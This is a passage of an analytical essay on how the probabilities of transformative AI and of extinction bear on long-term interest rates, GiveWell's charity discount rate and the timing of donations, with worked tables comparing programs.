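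Either way, expected riches would no longer discourage saving, but expected extinction still would. Suppose an extra dollar were as useful with aligned AI as without it. With the model's other inputs unchanged, the 30-year rate would be 2.8% if AI never caused extinction, about 3.2% if it did so 15% of the time, and 6.3% if it always did. An investor would then need the probability of extinction, and the combined probability would be close to useless.

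The value of σ also matters. The paper compares changes in expected growth with changes in real rates, using forecasts for 89 countries, and its estimates of σ range from 0.2 to 1, with an average of 0.53. (In the paper's version of the Ramsey rule, σ is one divided by the post's σ.) At a σ of 0.5, an extra dollar loses value more slowly as people get richer. Raising the chance of misalignment from 0% to 100% would then increase the model's 30-year rate by more than one percentage point, instead of half a point.

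The model also requires a probability of extinction, not a p(doom) that includes disasters people survive. Chow and colleagues note that economists expect such disasters to lower real rates, because people save as a precaution. Suppose that in the 15% of outcomes that are bad, people survived but consumed a tenth of what they would have without AI. An extra dollar would be worth ten times as much to them, and the model's 30-year rate would fall below 2%, lower than with no AI. Someone who counted permanent disempowerment as extinction could therefore get even the direction of the effect on rates wrong.

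### What investors seemed to expect

The 30-year real interest rate in the United States was below zero in March 2022 and 1.6% at the end of that year. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was further away than Cotra thought or bond markets were badly mistaken. They leaned toward the first explanation.

The model overstates rates even without AI, giving 2.8% when the actual rate was 1.6%. They attribute this to its simplicity and compare increases instead of levels:

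| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

Real rates had never passed 5% in Chow and colleagues' data, so the last two rows look incompatible with what investors expected in 2022. The evidence against the smaller increases is weaker. The 30-year rate rose by two points during 2022 alone, and Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much likelier causes than AI. If ordinary events can move the rate that far, it is hard to identify a one-point effect of AI with much confidence.

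The link between growth and interest rates has reasonable support. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next ten years. But in the paper's comparisons of changes, expected growth never explained more than a tenth of the variation in rates.

The evidence on extinction is indirect, since no market has priced a known change in that risk. Chow and colleagues rely mainly on studies of individuals. People in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Surveys from the Cold War are less helpful. The forum post cites research in which people who feared nuclear war saved less, but the paper reports that greater fear mostly went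 with more saving. People might also hope to survive a nuclear war, which gives them a reason to save.

Readers of the forum post mostly objected to its reliance on markets. One argued that a price can only reflect what traders have thought about, and that hardly any had a probability of transformative AI in mind. Another thought that some investors might have a view about the next five or ten years, but that almost nobody would try to forecast 30 years ahead. A third pointed out that the trading firm Jane Street, where many people know the arguments about AI, doesn't make multi-year bets on interest rates.

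Supporters replied that ignoring the question would be expensive. By the post's estimate, a three-point rise in long-term rates would take about $1 trillion off the value of US government bonds, so anyone who predicted it could make a lot of money. The potential profit is a good reason to look for a market mistake, but a weaker reason to bet on one. Another reader noted that an investor who is right too early might wait a decade for the market to agree, and then have only a few years of normal life left to use the money.

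Several readers compared this with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Some people in the discussion were stocking up on supplies two weeks before share prices began to crash on February 20, 2020. Others replied that investors were sensibly waiting for confirmed spread outside China, which came at about the time of the crash. Even if the market was slow, the delay lasted only weeks, but a pandemic is a familiar kind of event and this one was already under way.

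The 1.6% rate is also from 2022, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved much earlier since then. The low rate now looks like weaker evidence for long timelines and somewhat stronger evidence that bond investors weren't thinking about AI. Using the argument today means redoing it with a current interest rate.

Even a very high interest rate would not show which outcome investors expected. Share prices are not a reliable way to tell either. Aligned AI could raise company profits and extinction would wipe them out, but Chow and colleagues point out that faster growth also raises the interest rate at which investors discount those profits, so share prices could fall even if everyone expected a boom. Share prices might also not reflect the gains if the company that builds transformative AI is private or the government seizes its profits.

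Someone who thinks interest rates are too low can act on that in two ways. The first is to bet that rates will rise, and the value of this bet depends on how much of the combined probability is extinction. It pays off only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the winnings, so it would pay nothing if AI killed everyone overnight. The second is to borrow money now and spend it, perhaps on AI safety research, which doesn't depend on that split. Chow and colleagues note that borrowing makes sense even if the market never corrects itself, because repayment matters little to someone who will be either dead or very rich when the loan falls due.

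### GiveWell's discount rate

GiveWell recommends charities to donors by estimating how much good each one does per dollar. Some of that good comes decades later. For example, a child treated for parasitic worms may earn more as an adult. GiveWell reduces the value of later benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay so that it can compare them with immediate ones.

GiveWell (2020) recommended a rate of 4% a year, the sum of three parts:

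- 1.7% because people will probably be richer in the future, so a given gain will matter less to them
- 0.9% because early gains can lead to others that GiveWell doesn't measure, such as those from better nutrition
- 1.4% for "temporal uncertainty", the chance each year that some event prevents the expected benefits

The examples of such events are "major changes in economic structure, catastrophe, or political instability". The 1.4% is therefore already a kind of combined probability. It covers both good and bad upheavals and assumes that either kind would eliminate a future benefit.

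In the 2020 note, GiveWell applied the discount rate to gains in income but not to the value of preventing deaths, so some charities are far more sensitive to the rate than others. Joshi, of the charity research group SoGive, reviewed the rate for a contest in which GiveWell invited criticism. Raising it from 4% to 5% lowered the estimated value of deworming charities by about 17–19%, but lowered the estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, by only 5%. Raising it to 10% lowered the estimates by about 64–68% and 14%, respectively.

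Bed nets also provide most of their protection within a few years. According to GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)*, a net gives the equivalent of 1.2 to 2 years of full protection over a three-year cycle. Transformative AI would have to arrive and reach poor villages within about three years to make the net itself unnecessary.

### Adding transformative AI to the rate

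The toy estimate of a 3.8% yearly chance of transformative AI comes from a 2022 forum post by Oscar Delaney, who argued that GiveWell's 1.4% was too low because transformative AI is the kind of major change that figure should cover. Delaney took Cotra's 50% chance by 2040 and spread it evenly over 18 years, using 1 − 0.5^(1/18). The same method gave 1.9% for a survey with a median date of 2059.

The 3.8% is 2.4 points above GiveWell's 1.4%. Delaney assumed that most of the 1.4% covered dangers other than AI, and rounded the increase up to 3 points to keep some allowance for them. That raised the total rate from 4% to 7%, which cut the value of deworming by 45–46%. For the survey's later date, Delaney suggested a total of about 5%, which cut the value by 19%.

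As Delaney acknowledged, a constant yearly chance puts too much probability on the next few years, and a better model would track the chance that the world had not yet changed by each future date. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact figures. If any arrival of transformative AI ended the benefits of deworming, GiveWell would need only the combined hazard, regardless of whether people survived.

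One reader replied that it could matter a great deal. If transformative AI arrives and people survive, its effects might not reach the poorest countries for years, and deworming would keep producing benefits in the meantime. Saving a child's life might even become more valuable, because the child could grow up in a much richer world with better medicine and live far longer. The reader suggested discounting life-saving work only for the chance of extinction or global catastrophe. Delaney had pictured a world that quickly either collapsed or grew by at least 20% a year, and accepted that the reader's point weakened the conclusion. But Delaney doubted that the delay in reaching poor countries would be long enough to matter much.

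Suppose that transformative AI has a 3.8% chance of arriving each year and, as in the interest-rate model, causes immediate extinction in 15% of cases. After 40 years, there is a 79% chance that it has arrived and a 12% chance that it has killed everyone. Before any other discounting, a benefit due in 40 years keeps 21% of its value if the arrival of transformative AI would end it, and 88% if only extinction would.

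Whether the combined probability is the right input for deworming depends on how transformative AI would affect the extra earnings from treatment. GiveWell measures income gains in percentages, and its cost-effectiveness page (2026) counts doubling a very poor person's consumption as one unit of value. If a healthier childhood still raised someone's income by 10% in a very wealthy world, that 10% might be worth as much as it is now. But if AI did all the work and everyone lived on the same basic income, a healthier childhood would add nothing to anyone's earnings.

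The interest-rate model can largely ignore how the combined probability is split between transformative AI and extinction, but a charity evaluator can't. A bond pays a fixed number of dollars, which is worth little to someone who has become a hundred times richer. A health program may raise income by a fixed percentage or give someone decades of life, and those benefits can stay as valuable or become more valuable as people get richer.

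Rethink Priorities, a research organization that GiveWell commissioned to review its discount rate in 2023, discounts a percentage gain by (η − 1)g, where g is the growth rate and η plays the same role as σ in the Ramsey rule. GiveWell used an η of 1.59 to set its discount rate but an η of 1 elsewhere in the same analyses. With an η of 1, this part of the rate is zero at any level of growth. With an η of 1.59, it is just under 2% a year at ordinary growth of about 3%, and about 18% a year at growth of 30%. Transformative AI with survival would then be almost as bad for deworming's estimated value as extinction, whereas with an η of 1 it need not reduce that value at all.

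### How reviewers counted AI

Joshi's rough estimate for the events that the 1.4% is meant to cover was 2.3% a year. Pandemics made up 1 percentage point of that, nuclear weapons 0.5, other conflicts 0.5, miscellaneous dangers 0.2 and AI only 0.1.

Joshi's 0.1% figure for AI is 38 times lower than Delaney's 3.8%, mostly because the two were counting different outcomes. Joshi converted Ord's 10% risk from AI over a century to a yearly rate, which covers only catastrophe. Delaney's figure covers every arrival of transformative AI, including those that make people rich. Adding the two figures would therefore count the AI catastrophes twice.

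Joshi suggested an overall rate of 4.8%, which would lower the value of deworming by about 15%. This rate includes a small reduction for uncertainty about the rate itself. *GiveWell misuses discount rates*, a companion to Delaney's post, expands on this point. It argues that GiveWell should calculate a program's value at each plausible rate and average the results, because a low rate adds more to the value of distant benefits than a high rate takes away. For example, a benefit 30 years away keeps 55% of its value at a 2% rate and 17% at 6%. The average is 36%, whereas a single rate of 4% gives 31%. Someone unsure whether transformative AI is near or far should therefore cut the value of deworming by less than their average hazard would suggest.

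Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* recommended keeping the 1.4%, with low confidence and after little time spent on it. It found that GiveWell's definition is unusually broad, since most organizations outside effective altruism count only death or extinction under this heading. Among groups linked to effective altruism, estimates of the yearly risk of catastrophe ranged from about 0.1% to Joshi's 2.3%. Open Philanthropy used 0.225% a year for extinction over periods longer than 25 years, based on Ord's estimate of one in six. At that rate, the cumulative risk reaches one in six after about 81 years. Spreading the same risk over Ord's full century would give 0.18% a year.

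These extinction rates cannot replace GiveWell's 1.4%, because they leave out upheavals that people survive. But an extinction rate may be the better choice for a program whose benefits depend on people being alive and not on the economy staying much the same.

Rethink Priorities recommended a total rate of 4.3%, mainly because it expected faster growth in poor countries. It said the rate would fall to 2.3% if GiveWell used an η of 1 throughout. Its review did not cover averaging over several possible rates, which it and GiveWell had agreed was beyond its scope.

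Outside experts assessed the review in January 2026. *Evaluation 2 of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) called both 4.0% and 4.3% reasonable, and suggested that the right rates for different regions probably differ by more than 0.3 percentage points. Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026) reported a more important criticism in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*. Because GiveWell applies its 4% to percentage gains in consumption, the equivalent rate for a fixed sum of money is more than 7%. The higher figure is the right one to compare with the interest rate on a bond.

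All these reviews discuss the 4% rate, but GiveWell may not use it today. GiveWell's cost-effectiveness page, updated in September 2026, gives no discount rate. It does give the minimum for funding a program, which has been six times the value of GiveWell's benchmark, a cash gift to someone in poverty, since May 2026. A change in the rate matters most for programs close to that minimum. At a 7% rate, a deworming program worth ten times the benchmark would drop to about five and a half times, and GiveWell would turn it down.

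### Deciding when to give

The combined probability is also useful to a donor choosing between giving now and investing the money to give later. If transformative AI made the world rich, there would be less need for the donor's money, and if people died out, there would be nobody to help. Both possibilities are reasons to give sooner.

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has acted partly on this reasoning. In July 2026 it raised that year's funding for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. It explained in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that it did so mainly because it expected other donors to give much more in future, and secondarily because transformative AI, "if navigated safely", could make the world far richer and reduce the need for aid. It mentions only the good outcome, but a risk of extinction would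 also favor spending a fixed budget on global health sooner. However, extinction risk might also persuade the donor to move some of that budget to making AI safer, and that decision requires knowing how the combined probability divides between the two outcomes.

Funders have only recently begun to ask which health programs would still be worthwhile after transformative AI. Mousa, announcing a call for proposals on the subject, writes that global health philanthropy has "historically assumed relative continuity with the past".

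### One combined probability, two decisions

Suppose a donor can afford to fund only one of three programs. The first gives hungry families food this year. The second improves children's health so that they earn more as adults. The third saves young children's lives. The table gives each program an invented value in three kinds of future. It doesn't separate extinction after transformative AI from extinction without it, because these programs lose the same benefits either way.

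| Program | Neither | Transformative AI with survival | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food this year | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Higher earnings later | 120 | 10 | 10 |
| Saving children's lives | 100 | 100 | 20 |

The food arrives before anything else can happen, so its value doesn't change. The earnings program loses most of its value if AI replaces human work or if everyone dies. The children get the full benefit of their lives if they survive, but only a few extra years if humanity dies out.

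Two advisers each tell the donor there is a 50% chance of transformative AI, extinction or both. The optimist divides this into 45% for transformative AI with survival and 5% for extinction. The pessimist reverses the two figures.

| Program | Expected value (optimist) | Expected value (pessimist) |
|---|---|---|
| Food this year | 70 | 70 |
| Higher earnings later | 65 | 65 |
| Saving children's lives | 96 | 64 |

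A donor who believes the optimist should save lives, and one who believes the pessimist should buy food. The life-saving program ranks best on the optimist's view and worst on the pessimist's, although the combined probability is the same. If the donor were choosing only between food and earnings, the advisers' disagreement wouldn't matter, since both calculations favor food.

If the combined probability is 50%, saving lives is the best choice as long as extinction accounts for less than 37.5 percentage points of it. The donor therefore only needs to judge whether the probability of extinction is below 37.5%.

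With the same values, the forecaster who gives T a 60% chance, X a 15% chance and both a 12% chance would value the life-saving program at 88, the food at 70 and the earnings program at 51. If the forecaster wrongly treated T and X as mutually exclusive, they would put the chance of neither at 25% instead of 37% and value the earnings program at 37.5, about a quarter too low. They would still value the life-saving program at 88, because its value depends only on the chance of extinction, which stays at 15%.
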